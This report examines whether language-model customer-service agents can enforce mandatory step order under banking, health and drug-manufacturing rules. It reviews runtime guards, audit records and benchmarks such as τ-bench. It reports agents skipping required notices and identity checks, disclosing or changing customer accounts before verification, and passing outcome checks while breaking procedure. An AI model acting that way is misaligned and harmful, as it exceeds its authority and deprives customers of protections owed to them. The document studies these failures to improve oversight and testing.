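# Can language models reliably enforce mandatory step order in regulated business workflows?

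## Agents, procedures and steps that must come first

A customer-service agent is a language model that talks with customers and acts by calling software tools. Banks, insurers and health services would like to give such agents work whose steps must follow a prescribed order. A bank, for example, must verify a caller's identity before reading out account details and get the customer's agreement before filing anything in their name. Human staff learn this order from training and manuals, while an agent usually gets it as written instructions.

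### How an agent acts

Before the conversation starts, the firm supplies written instructions and a list of tools, with a description of each tool and its inputs. One tool might look up a transaction, and another might file a dispute. When the customer's message arrives, the model produces either a reply or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and fills in its inputs. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, states that "the model never runs anything on its own." The firm's code reads the request, runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation. It then sends the whole conversation back to the model, which again produces either a reply or a tool call. The loop normally ends when the model writes an answer instead of another tool call.

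This loop doesn't keep track of steps. Unless the firm adds a separate record of progress, the model has to infer at every turn, from the text it is given, what has already happened and what is due next. However, other software can inspect the model's request and refuse it before the firm's code runs it.

The instructions often contain a standard operating procedure (SOP), which sets out the steps of a task, their order and the exceptions. *Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a loan application, in which the agent verifies the applicant's identity, evaluates their credit, reviews their finances and assesses the risk before deciding on the loan. If the agent skips the risk assessment and approves the loan, the applicant gets what they wanted, but the lender has taken on a risk that nobody assessed.

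Real procedures are messier than a checklist because the next step often depends on the result of the last one. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (Laskar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) lists what the agent must handle along the way: information the customer has not given yet, tools that return errors, customers who refuse, and requests that fall outside the procedure.

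The simplest ordering requirement in an SOP is a precedence rule. It allows step B only after step A has happened in the same run, and often A must also have produced a particular result. The rule does not require B to happen, so an agent that does nothing satisfies every precedence rule.

People tend to leave out the result that the earlier step must produce. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) formalizes a policy from a simulated online shop that requires the agent to confirm the customer's ID before doing anything else. For looking up an order, the formal version requires that the earlier identification succeeded, that the order exists, and that the person identified owns it. An agent that identified one customer and then opened another customer's order would break this rule, even though it performed the two steps in the right sequence.

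### A disputed debit

A customer phones her bank to say that she never authorized a $100 debit. The agent verifies her identity and reads the transaction. It gives her a notice that the law requires in her case, drafts the dispute, and asks her to confirm the draft. After she agrees, it submits the dispute. *CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of 120 test tasks for customer-service agents in regulated fields, opens with a dispute of this kind.

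The notice is the step that an agent can most easily skip undetected. A US bank may require a customer who reports an error by phone to confirm it in writing within 10 business days. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.11 Procedures for resolving errors*, part of a federal rule called Regulation E, requires such a bank to tell the customer this, and where to send the confirmation, when she makes the report. A bank that needs more than 10 business days to investigate must normally credit the disputed sum to the account in the meantime, but not if it required written confirmation and never received it. A customer who isn't told about the requirement will probably not send the confirmation, and so could miss out on the credit.

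This example includes two different confirmations. The written confirmation is the customer's letter about the error, which comes from Regulation E. Her spoken yes to the draft authorizes the agent to file. Yu and colleagues added that step as a control, and the regulation does not require it.

The order is also looser than a numbered list suggests. Procedures commonly fix the order of only some pairs of steps. For example, Yu and colleagues check that the agent gives the notice before asking the customer to confirm the draft. That check doesn't depend on whether the agent reads the transaction before or after giving the notice.

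Suppose two agents take the same call. The table shows each agent's trace, the ordered record of messages, tool calls and results in one run.

| Event | Position in trace A | Position in trace B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent verifies the customer's identity | 1 | 1 |
| Agent reads the $100 transaction | 2 | 2 |
| Agent explains the written confirmation and gives the address | 3 | missing |
| Agent drafts the dispute | 4 | 3 |
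| Customer confirms the draft | 5 | 4 |
| Dispute goes in | 6 | 5 |
| Final record | one dispute, $100, unauthorized | one dispute, $100, unauthorized |

An outcome check tests only whether the final records are correct, and both runs pass it. A process check tests whether the trace contains the required steps in the required order, and only trace A passes. Trace B is a false pass, meaning a run that passes the outcome check but fails the process check. False passes are common, at least in testing. Yu and colleagues counted 466 in 840 runs by seven models.

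Software can check a rule only if the trace records the events the rule covers. Kamath and colleagues record each tool call's inputs and outputs and the state of the tools, which is enough to check a rule about looking up orders. It would not be enough to check that the agent gave the bank's notice if the agent told the customer without calling a tool, because the notice would then appear only in the messages. Yu and colleagues also record the messages and the customer's confirmations. Their trace is append-only, meaning the software adds each event at the end and never rewrites an earlier one.

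### Following, enforcing and proving

People who say that an agent "keeps the order" can mean three quite different things.

The weakest claim is that the agent follows the required order most of the time, or even every time anyone has looked. This claim is about frequency, which instructions can raise. According to *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026), a prompt makes an agent more likely to take paths that respect the policy, but if the model proposes a forbidden action anyway, the prompt has no mechanism to stop it. Kamath and colleagues describe a case from the simulated shop in which a customer gave an order number and asked to return a digital camera. The policy told the agent to identify the customer first, and a second language model evaluated the agent's output as a guardrail. The agent still looked up the order straight away and disclosed its details to someone it had not identified.

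Human staff don't always follow procedures either. *Error Resolution Under Regulation E* (Sonbuchner, 2025), written by a Federal Reserve examiner, describes banks that opened debit investigations late or took longer than 10 business days without crediting the customer's account. An agent that sometimes makes mistakes is therefore not necessarily worse than the staff it replaces, though a fault in one widely used agent can recur across many calls.

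A firm enforces a step order only when violations cannot occur, so something other than the model must control whether a request is executed. A checker that the agent is supposed to consult is not enough. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* calls that arrangement voluntary compliance, since the agent may skip the call, and reserves "enforced" for designs in which every proposed action must go through the check before it runs.

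Even then, "cannot" covers only the rules that somebody has written into the software. In the default set-up of Yu and colleagues, the model has no tool for submitting a dispute, so the surrounding software submits it, after the customer has confirmed the draft and only if the fields match what she confirmed. This makes submission before confirmation impossible, but Trace B is still possible because the software does not check for the notice before it submits. Enforcement therefore has to be assessed for each rule rather than for the agent as a whole.

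Proving that the steps were followed in order is a separate task, done afterwards. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes an agent's configuration, which can show what the agent could do, from a record of the run, which alone can show what it did. It defines a claim about an agent as auditable only if someone has specified the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for deciding whether the claim holds. "Our agent handles disputes properly" is too vague to meet this definition, but "Every customer who reported an error by phone in March was told about the written confirmation before confirming a draft" could meet it if the bank also specified the policy version and the records needed to check the claim.

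Those records may still be insufficient. *Auditable Agents* (2026) allows three verdicts on a policy: the run complied, the run violated it, or the record lacks the information needed to decide. A bank that stores tool calls but discards the conversation could easily get the third verdict for the debit notice, because its stored versions of trace A and trace B might be identical.

These abilities do not always occur together in practice. An agent can follow the order on every call for a year without giving the bank any way to prove it, and a complete record can establish a violation that nothing prevented. A firm that wants both prevention and proof can at least derive them from one policy. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) tries this with two versions of a policy, one that runs inside the agent's loop and another that an outside auditor can run on a stored trace with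 a standard tool. The two versions gave the same verdicts on all 720 traces in the comparison, which is good evidence that they express the same policy. The comparison could not test whether that policy correctly expresses the law.

### Where the order can live

Older software had much less trouble keeping steps in order. An automated phone menu is essentially a state machine, a program with a fixed set of states and fixed conditions for moving from one to the next. In VoiceXML 2.0, a language for writing such menus from the web standards body W3C, the developer writes a form with a list of items, such as questions to the caller. The program repeatedly picks the first item that still lacks an answer, asks for it, and stores the reply. In the simplest and most common type of form, the items run once each, from top to bottom. One sample form collects a credit card's type, number and expiry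 date, reads them back, and submits the order only if the caller says yes, whatever else the caller says. If the caller says no, the program clears the answers and starts again.

Office software worked in a similar way. The *Terminology & Glossary* (1999) of the Workflow Management Coalition, an industry body, describes a workflow engine as software that interprets a process definition, starts each activity and moves the case to the next. The engine could also record every change of state as audit data, so the same program could enforce the order and produce the evidence for it.

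It could do this partly because it did not handle the difficult part, the conversation with the customer. The glossary puts wholly manual activities outside the automated workflow, and when a clerk dealt with the customer by phone, the conversation was one of them. The engine could hold back a form until the clerk had ticked a box marked "notice given", but it could not check what the clerk had said. Phone menus did deal with the customer directly, by accepting only the answers on their list. In W3C's sample dialogue for the credit card form, the caller answers the first question with "Discover", a real card brand that the form does not include, and the program replies that it did not understand.

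That rigidity is a large part of why firms want language models. Balaji and colleagues grant that phone menus enforce a fixed flow for compliance, but they blame the same inflexibility for callers' frustration. The number of procedures is another reason. Laskar and colleagues, who work at the business-phone company Dialpad, mined about 350,000 customer-service transcripts from ten industries and found 858 clusters of similar workflows before filtering for quality. Writing a rigid script by hand for each one, covering all the ways a customer might depart from it, would take a great deal of work.

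Bank of America says its assistant, which more than 18,000 service staff use, has shortened calls by nearly a minute on average (Bacudo, 2026, *Bank of America adds AI to EricaAssist for faster calls*). The tool summarizes and makes suggestions while a human employee talks to the customer, so it is evidence of banking's interest in language models, not of their reliability when they handle customers alone.

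Once a language model does handle the customer, the order of the steps can live in three places.

- **The model's instructions.** A prompt-only agent has the whole procedure in its instructions and chooses each next step itself.
- **An orchestrator.** This is software outside the model that tracks progress and decides which step comes next, leaving the model to carry out the current one.
- **A runtime guard.** This software lets the model choose, but it checks each proposed tool call against rules and blocks those that break them.

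The word "orchestrator" can mislead because the literature uses it in two ways. Laskar and colleagues use it for a layer that decides which procedure a request belongs to and then hands over to a model, which works through the steps on its own. The model's instructions still set the order of steps within the procedure. Balaji and colleagues' orchestrator does control the steps. It treats the SOP as a state machine, reads the result of each tool call, and then replaces the model's instructions and available tools with those for the next step. They report that systems of this design handle more than 6,000 calls a day for clients of their company, Observe.AI.

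A firm can enforce some steps in software and leave others to the model's instructions. Yu and colleagues use software to control the submission but leave the debit notice to the model's instructions, so a customer can confirm every detail of a correctly filed dispute without ever being told about the letter.

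## What the rules require about order

Regulation E determines whether a bank may rely on the model's instructions for the debit notice. It sets when the bank must tell the customer about the written confirmation and makes the bank responsible for ensuring that this happens. Most rules about dealing with customers work this way. The main exceptions are in medicine manufacturing, where a US rule requires software that enforces the order of steps and a European draft would exclude language models from the most sensitive work.

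### Duties owed to the customer

Regulation E, as published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), requires the debit notice "when the consumer gives the oral notification," but doesn't place it before or after any particular tool call. A bank whose agent gave the notice right after filing the dispute, with the customer still on the line, could reasonably argue that it had complied. The same agent would fail the check that Yu and colleagues use, which requires the notice before the request to confirm the draft, an event that software can find in a trace.

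Before any of this applies, someone has to recognize that the customer has reported an error. Under the CFPB's commentary, a customer who only asks whether a payment has gone through has not reported one. But the regulation counts a request for more information about a transfer if the customer is trying to find out whether something went wrong. Two callers could ask about the same $100 debit in slightly different words, and the bank would owe the notice to only one of them, even though a log of tool calls might look the same for both.

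After the customer reports an error, the bank usually has 10 business days to investigate. It has one business day to correct an error after finding one, and three business days to report the result after finishing the investigation. Unlike a precedence rule, which only blocks step B until step A has happened, a deadline requires step B once step A has happened, so an agent that does nothing will miss it.

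Health privacy law comes much closer to a pure precedence rule. The rules under HIPAA, the main US law on the privacy of medical information, bind health insurers and most providers of care. eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, in the text in force in July 2026, requires that "prior to any disclosure" the rules permit, these organizations verify who is asking and whether that person has the authority to see the information, unless they already know. These are separate checks, since a caller may prove who she is and still have no right to her brother's test results.

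The check must come before the disclosure, but the rules are flexible about how it is done. An organization may rely on documents that look valid if that is reasonable in the circumstances, and a badge or an official letterhead can be enough to identify a public official. For some disclosures, such as those to relatives involved in a patient's care, professional judgment can replace a formal check. When patients ask for their own records, the responsible federal office expects "reasonable steps" and does not prescribe a form of verification, according to the law firm Farrell Fritz. Software can make sure that some check came before the disclosure, but the organization still has to decide whether the check was good enough.

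Mortgage rules also require waiting periods. Under Regulation Z, at 12 CFR 1026.19(e), a lender must send the borrower a Loan Estimate within three business days of the application and at least seven business days before closing, when the borrower becomes bound to the loan. Paragraph (f) requires the borrower to receive a Closing Disclosure, which sets out the final terms, at least three business days before closing.

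"Business day" has two meanings in these paragraphs. For the deadline after the application, it means a day on which the lender's offices are open for substantially all of its business. For the waits before closing, it means any day except Sundays and federal holidays. Saturday counts toward those waits, so a borrower who receives the Closing Disclosure on a Thursday can usually close the following Monday. Certain late changes to the loan, such as a new prepayment penalty, restart the three-day wait, and a borrower with a genuine personal financial emergency can waive the wait in writing. To determine whether the lender complied, the checker needs the date of receipt and a record of any change or waiver, in addition to a trace that shows the disclosure before the closing. Ordinary code can count the days once it has this information.

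Under 31 CFR 1020.220, a US bank must generally obtain a new individual customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number before it opens an account, but it may verify the customer's identity from those details within a reasonable time afterwards. The bank's procedures must cover what the customer may do with the account in the meantime, and when to close it if verification fails.

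| Duty | Order or timing | What a checker needs besides the list of tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Notice about written confirmation | When the customer reports the error | What the customer said, and whether the bank requires confirmation |
| Investigation of the error | Promptly after the report, then by fixed deadlines | The dates, and whether the bank gave provisional credit |
| Health disclosure | Verification first | What the organization already knew, and the requester's authority |
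| Mortgage closing | Disclosure first, then a wait | Date of receipt, later changes, any waiver |
| New bank account | Details first, verification before or after opening | Whether any delay was reasonable |

### Legal duties and house rules

A bank may well prefer to finish verification before it opens an account, and the federal rule allows this. Suppose the bank's SOP requires that order, but an agent collects the four details, opens the account and completes verification ten minutes later. A process check based on the SOP would record a violation, even though ten minutes is very probably a reasonable time under the federal rule.

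A count of violations is hard to interpret without knowing where each rule came from. If an agent broke the order in 50 of 1,000 runs, it could have broken the law 50 times, or it could have departed from a cautious practice that the firm was free to drop without telling anyone. Yu and colleagues cite a source for each regulatory requirement in their test, but still caution that a false pass is not in itself a finding of legal non-compliance.

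A company's internal rules can become legally binding, however. The account-opening rule requires a bank to implement a written identification program. If that program includes the stricter order, an agent that ignores the order may put the bank in breach of the rule, even though the rule itself would have allowed a looser order.

A stricter order can also be unlawful. Under the commentary to Regulation E, a bank must begin investigating promptly after a customer reports an error by phone, and its agent may not wait for written confirmation. If the bank asks for a signed statement, it may not delay starting or completing the investigation until the statement arrives. A report is also valid without an account number if the bank can identify the account another way, so the agent may not refuse such a report until the customer finds the number.

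An agent that followed such an SOP perfectly would break the law on every call of this kind, and a process check based on the SOP would still pass it. Enforcing the SOP in software would be worse, because the software would block an agent that tried to start the investigation on time. Before a firm measures or enforces an order, it therefore needs to know whether the law requires, permits or forbids that order.

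### Rules about the software itself

Most of these duties would apply equally to work done on paper, but a few regulations also address the computer system. Part 11 of the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) regulations covers electronic records that firms keep to satisfy the agency's other rules, such as production records for a drug. For systems whose access the firm controls, eCFR's *Controls for closed systems* requires operational checks "to enforce permitted sequencing of steps and events, as appropriate."

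When the FDA issued the rule, it explained in the Federal Register (1997), the government's official journal, that the checks should ensure that nobody carries out operations outside the order the firm has laid down. It accepted commenters' suggestion to call them "operational system checks" because it intended the computer to perform them. When another commenter asked whether the required controls had to be part of the software or could exist in written form, the agency said it expected firms to build operational checks into hardware and software. It also refused to limit the checks to critical steps, since even a step that isn't critical may have to happen at the right time relative to others. The firm therefore chooses the order, and the regulation gives that order legal force by requiring the firm's system to enforce it.

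The rule requires operational system checks on sequencing only "as appropriate." The FDA confirmed in 1997 that these checks, unlike most of the controls on the list, are not mandatory in every case, and the rule contains no test for when they are appropriate. In *Part 11, Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (2003), guidance that does not bind the agency or the public, the FDA said it would interpret Part 11 more narrowly and would not normally enforce several requirements, including those on validation and audit trails, while it reconsidered them. It still intended to enforce the requirement for operational system checks.

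A runtime guard or an orchestrator fits the rule much better than a language model with the right instructions. The rule requires a system to "enforce" the right order, and a prompt only makes the wrong order less likely. A prompted model might still count as the check, because a model is software and the rule doesn't use the word "deterministic", meaning that the same input always produces the same output.

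Part 11 also requires audit trails that the computer generates and time-stamps. In its 1997 explanation, the FDA said that operators must not be able to write or change them. It noted that without time stamps, it may be nearly impossible to establish the order in which workers added ingredients to a drug. If the same reasoning applies to an AI agent, the agent's own summary of what it did would be weak evidence, but the FDA said at the time that it was mainly concerned with the integrity of human actions.

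Europe's proposal is more explicit about language models. In July 2025 the European Commission and PIC/S, a cooperation scheme for medicines inspectors, opened a consultation on an AI annex to the guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP), the standards for making medicines. The draft, PIC/S's *Annex 22*, covers critical uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For these uses, it would allow only models that have stopped learning and always give the same output for the same input. Under the draft, large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications." Firms could use them in other manufacturing work if qualified staff took responsibility for checking that the outputs were suitable.

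A deterministic model, which always gives the same answer, can still break the required order by skipping the same step every time. A runtime guard can block every out-of-order action, even when the model's wording varies from run to run. But the draft excludes the model itself from critical work, so a firm could not safely assume that adding a guard would make a language model acceptable there.

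In November 2026, Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant, reported in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* that the annex was still a consultation draft and had drawn about 1,300 comments. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) had hoped for a final document by the end of the year, but minutes of a June meeting published by the EMA (2026) put publication in early 2027.

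Regulators may drop the exclusion of language models. Notes from the EMA (2026) show that industry representatives asked them at a February meeting to consider language models for critical uses under a robust risk-based framework. Before an expert workshop in the summer, GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reported that the agency was reassessing the exclusion. For now, the draft shows what European regulators were willing to propose in 2025, and firms have no final text to comply with.

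### What financial supervisors have said

Financial supervisors have been less prescriptive. FINRA, which oversees brokerage firms in the United States, regards its rules as technologically neutral, so they apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) warns that AI agents may act without human approval or exceed the authority the user meant to give them, and that their multi-step reasoning can be hard to trace, which complicates an audit.

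FINRA lists things that firms "may wish to consider", including how to track an agent's actions and decisions, where to involve a human, and how to set up guardrails to restrict the agent. For generative AI in general, it also mentions storing prompts and outputs and recording which model version the firm used and when. None of these is a new requirement, but FINRA's Rule 3110 already requires each firm to have a reasonably designed supervisory system tailored to its business. An examiner could hardly fault a firm merely for lacking a runtime guard, but could ask whether its supervision was reasonable without one.

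The UK's Financial Conduct Authority took a similar position in September 2025, saying it planned no extra regulations for AI and would rely on its existing framework.

Singapore has gone further and written guidelines specifically for AI. Its central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), issued them on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and explicitly include AI agents. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* lists October 2027 as the starting date for the parts on oversight and risk management systems, and October 2028 for controls over the life cycle of an AI system. In the consultation version, MAS asked for human oversight, testing, monitoring and change management in proportion to the risk, according to Fintech News Singapore. MAS's chairman, Gan Kim Yong, called the approach principles-based, which leaves firms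 to choose how to control each step.

MAS came closer to addressing individual actions in *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime*, a July 2026 white paper written with banks and technology companies. Rahmat Lim's *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026) summarizes the proposed framework, which covers how agents' actions are authorized, when a human must step in, and what the system records at each decision. The framework is much closer to a specification for a runtime guard than anything in FINRA's report, but it is an industry proposal that firms don't have to follow.

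The human oversight that these documents recommend can miss errors that become visible only across many cases. Bhandari's article for Pharmaceutical Online describes a drug company whose AI tool proposed risk ratings for manufacturing problems. The quality team approved the ratings one at a time, and each looked reasonable. Nobody noticed that one site's problems were always rated medium or low until the company compared several months of results by site. Some of those problems should have been rated high, and the developers had never trained the model on data from that site. The case concerns classification, but a supervisor who approves disputes one at a time could just as easily miss that the agent leaves out a notice only for a certain kind of customer.

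### Does any rule demand deterministic control?

No rule discussed here requires deterministic control over a conversation with a bank customer or a patient. The FDA's sequencing clause comes closest to requiring it in any setting, but it covers electronic records under FDA rules and applies only where such checks are appropriate. Annex 22 would require deterministic models for critical work in medicine manufacturing if regulators adopted it unchanged. Elsewhere, the law requires a result, often along with records or supervision that help show it was achieved.

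There is a good textual case for reading the customer rules literally. They specify what the customer must receive or what the firm must check, but not what system the firm must use. Firms have long relied on trained staff to meet them, and staff are not deterministic either. The FDA clause shows that regulators can require enforcement in software when they want it, which makes it harder to read the same requirement into rules that don't mention it.

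The argument for a stricter reading is that these duties are owed to each customer. The HIPAA rule covers "any disclosure", and the notice clause in Regulation E has no acceptable failure rate. If a bank takes 1,000 oral error reports a day and its agent gives the notice in 99% of them, ten customers a day don't get it. A bank that knows this and could prevent it cheaply in software would struggle to describe its procedures as reasonable.

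Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, the statute behind Regulation E, a bank can defend itself against a customer's lawsuit by proving that a violation was an unintentional error made despite "procedures reasonably adapted to avoid" it. The law thus allows for some errors even by careful banks, but to use this defense, a bank that relied on a prompt would have to explain why it thought a prompt was enough.

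The textual case better describes what the law now requires, though the stricter reading is more persuasive as a prediction of what a court or an examiner might ask after a failure, especially a missed identity check. A firm can send a notice late, but it can't take back medical information given to the wrong person, and it is comparatively simple to block the tool that retrieves a patient's record until the check succeeds. The stricter reading is less persuasive when a duty depends on what the customer meant, because the software would first have to recognize reliably that the duty had arisen. A firm may therefore rely on instructions alone for most of these duties, but it remains responsible for every missed step, and it can't judge whether that choice is reasonable without knowing how often its agent misses one.

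## How a skipped or misplaced step is measured

To count missed steps, a firm first needs a definition of a miss that software can apply to a trace. Business process researchers already had one in Declare, a language for rules about which events may or must occur in a process, described in *Declarative Process Specifications* (Di Ciccio and Montali, 2022). In Declare, a trace is a finite list of events that happen one at a time, and each common kind of rule has a template.

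### Ordering rules as formulas

Alongside precedence rules, Declare has response rules, which require B to follow at some point after A. In the notation of *Time to Reason* (2026), a paper on teaching such rules to neural networks, the formulas are:

- Precedence: (¬B U A) ∨ G(¬B)
- Response: G(A → F B)

The symbol ¬ means "not", ∨ means "or", and → means "if, then". U means "until", G means "at every point from here to the end", and F means "now or at some later point". The left half of the precedence formula describes traces in which B does not happen until A happens. The right half adds traces in which B never happens.

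The table applies four such rules to the two traces of the disputed debit.

| Rule | Trace A | Trace B |
|---|---|---|
| Precedence: no confirmation of the draft until the agent has given the notice | holds | broken |
| Precedence: no submission until the customer has confirmed | holds | holds |
| Response: after the identity check, eventually the notice | holds | broken |
| Response: after the notice, eventually the submission | holds | holds |

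Trace B breaks the precedence rule about the notice as soon as the customer confirms the draft, and nothing the agent does afterwards can undo the violation. To detect it, a program only has to remember whether the agent has given the notice yet. A violation of a response rule can't be confirmed until the trace ends, because the missing event could still occur.

If the agent gives the notice late, after the customer confirms but before the call ends, it breaks the precedence rule but satisfies the response rule, which requires a notice after the identity check. Checking both rules distinguishes a misplaced notice from a missing one. The bank needs to know which occurred because a late notice in the same call may well satisfy Regulation E, while a missing one does not.

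Trace B satisfies the last rule in the table only because the agent never gave the notice. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction, and it can make an agent look much better than it is. Suppose 900 of 1,000 customers hang up before confirming a draft, and the agent never gives the notice. The agent still satisfies the precedence rule in 90% of the runs. The violation rate among the 100 runs in which the customer confirmed is more useful, and it is 100%.

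Plain precedence also has a gap when one call covers two disputes, because a single notice at the start satisfies the rule for both confirmations. Declare has a stricter template, alternate precedence, which requires a new notice before each confirmation. The software can't determine which template is right, so someone has to decide whether the law or the SOP requires a second notice.

### What τ-bench compares

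*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) points out that tests of agents have mostly checked outcomes instead. The best-known example for customer service is *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), from the agent company Sierra. It has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. In each task, one language model plays the customer and follows an instruction that the agent can't see. The agent gets a policy document and tools for reading and changing a database.

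In one task the customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. If she can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves her more money, but she wants to know both amounts. To be correct, the agent must return the bottle, make no other change to the database, and mention the figures 54.04 and 41.64.

After the conversation, a program compares the final database with the one that the correct actions would have produced. It also searches the agent's messages for the required figures. The run scores 1 if both checks succeed and 0 otherwise. Yao and colleagues wrote each task so that only one final database could be correct, however much the conversation varies. This makes scoring fast, with no need for a human judge.

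The same design doesn't capture the order of the steps. Looking up a record or asking for consent doesn't change the database, so an agent that reads a customer's order before checking her identity ends up with the same database as one that checks first. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a full score may not mean the run succeeded, for example when an agent issues a return without the customer's explicit confirmation.

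This kind of test could catch the missing notice in trace B if its designers added the bank's address for written confirmations to the list of required text. But the program would accept the address anywhere in the conversation, so it would still pass an agent that gave the notice too late.

Comparing final databases can also reward an agent for doing nothing. OpenRouter, a company that routes requests to many providers' models, describes an example on its *τ²-Bench* leaderboard. A customer wants to cancel a ticket that the policy doesn't allow the agent to cancel, so the correct final database is unchanged. An agent that refuses every request or transfers every caller to a human passes this task, as does an agent that read the policy and applied it.

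### How much the outcome check misses

Estimates of how many successful runs violate a procedure vary widely because researchers count different things. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) used a language model to extract rules from agents' instructions and check traces against them. The traces came from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Of 58 full-scoring runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 48 broke at least one procedural rule.

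The model with the 83% figure most often violated the policy by writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which accounted for 449 of its 723 violations across all runs. The policy forbids this, but it would harm few customers. The same audit found seven instances in which another model, o4-mini, made account changes without the required identity check. A single violation rate would hide those seven, which matter far more to a bank than the 449.

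Cao and colleagues tested three models on the original τ-bench tasks and found violations in 27% to 78% of the successful runs, with GPT-5 at the low end. They checked each run against six conditions, including whether the agent's actions complied with the policy, whether it misquoted the policy, and whether it misreported a price. So the share of GPT-5's successful runs with a step out of order is at most 27%, and probably well below that. Yu and colleagues judge the outcome and process of each run separately, which makes their results easier to interpret.

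Both audits used language models as judges. Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline runs that their judge had flagged as successes with violations and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them. That precision is good, but it doesn't measure how many violations the judge missed. A formula applied to logged events avoids this problem wherever the log records the relevant step.

### Succeeding every time

An agent that follows the procedure on most calls may still fail on the next one. To measure consistency, Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds on the same task in all of k independent attempts. They run each task n times, count the c successes, and calculate:

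pass^k = C(c,k) / C(n,k), averaged over tasks

C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n, so the fraction is the share of possible k-run groups in which every run succeeded.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 runs of a task. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight runs, and 15 of them contain only successes, so pass^4 is 15/70, or 21%. Raising 6/8 to the fourth power gives 32%, but this method overestimates, on average, the true probability that four runs all succeed.

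Suppose a test has two tasks. One agent succeeds in 6 of 8 runs on each task, while another succeeds in all 8 runs of one task and 4 of 8 runs of the other. Both have an average success rate of 75%, but the first agent's pass^4 is 21% and the second's is 51%, because all of the second agent's failures are in one task. A firm could avoid those failures by not giving the second agent that task, but it can't do the same with the first agent, which fails on both.

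In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks, and its pass^8 in retail was about 25%. Cao and colleagues still found a gap between succeeding once and succeeding repeatedly in GPT-5, which scored 79% for a single retail run and 58% for pass^4. When they also required each run to meet their six conditions, pass^4 fell to 24%. The pass^k formula works with any definition of success, including a process check.

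### Corrected tasks and current scores

*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues at Amazon, 2025) audited the tasks and found ordering mistakes in some of the original answer keys. The airline's policy allows the agent to issue a compensation certificate for a delayed flight only after it has changed or cancelled the reservation. In one task, the answer key included the certificate but neither of those steps. An agent could therefore pass by breaking the required order, and it failed if it followed the policy.

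Another answer key accepted only one sequence of three changes to a booking, although the policy allowed others. Many of the instructions for the simulated customers were also too vague. One customer, for example, was told to pay with "the credit card" when she had two. Cuadron and colleagues estimated that errors had capped scores at about 70% for the airline and 92% for the shop. After they corrected the tasks and clarified the instructions, GPT-5's airline score rose from 45% to 79%. Princeton HAL now warns on *Benchmark*, a page on a public leaderboard for agents, that 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have known faults.

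*τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) extended the test with a telecom domain in which the simulated customer also has tools, so the agent has to guide the customer through some of the steps. According to the paper's conference summary, the best assistants tested solved only 34% to 49% of the new tasks. By May 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* leaderboard with 99.3% and its *Tau2 Retail* leaderboard with 91.9%.

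systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*, a wiki article, dates the next version, τ³-bench, to March 2026. As Sierra's *τ³-Bench* explains, it includes corrections from Amazon's audit and from contributors such as Anthropic, and it adds live voice calls and a banking domain with a large document collection. In calls with realistic noise and interruptions, voice agents completed 26% to 38% of tasks, compared with about 85% for text agents that reason before answering. Authentication was the main bottleneck, because an agent that misheard a name or an email address couldn't verify the caller. If the agent then refuses to continue, it fails the outcome check without breaking any precedence rule.

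The airline tasks remain the hardest of the three τ²-bench domains. In OpenRouter's results up to November 20, 2026, GPT-5.1 led with 80.0%, and more than 80 of the 141 entries scored between 70% and 80%. OpenRouter uses the test mainly to compare providers that run the same model, so small differences between the top models deserve little weight.

Scores from different publications are even harder to compare. GPT-5 scored 45% on the original airline tasks when Cuadron and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 play the customer, and 60% when Cao and colleagues used GPT-4.1. The two set-ups differed in other ways too, but OpenRouter warns that changing the simulated customer shifts the scores. A high score in any of these tables is good evidence that an agent reaches the right result, but much weaker evidence that it took the steps in the right order.

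### A payment study that counted handoffs

In *Beyond Task Success*, Huang, Chua and Wang (2026) measured step order directly in a payment system where several language model agents with different roles hand control to one another. They used 1,000 customer requests, divided equally among registering a card, viewing saved cards, making a payment, and irrelevant questions that the system should reject. They ran every request five times with each of 18 models, for a total of 90,000 runs.

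Their score compares the handoffs in a run with those in the expected workflow. If control passes from agent A to B and then to C, the run contains two handoffs, A to B and B to C. Recall is the share of expected handoffs that took place. Precision is the share of actual handoffs that belonged to the expected workflow. The score for the run is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

The expected workflow for a payment has 10 handoffs. Partway through, control returns to an agent that asks the customer for explicit confirmation, and only then does the system process the payment. In some runs, the models skipped this checkpoint and made only 8 handoffs, all of which belonged to the expected workflow:

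- Recall = 8/10 = 80%
- Precision = 8/8 = 100%
- F1 = 2 × 0.8 × 1 / (0.8 + 1) = 88.9%

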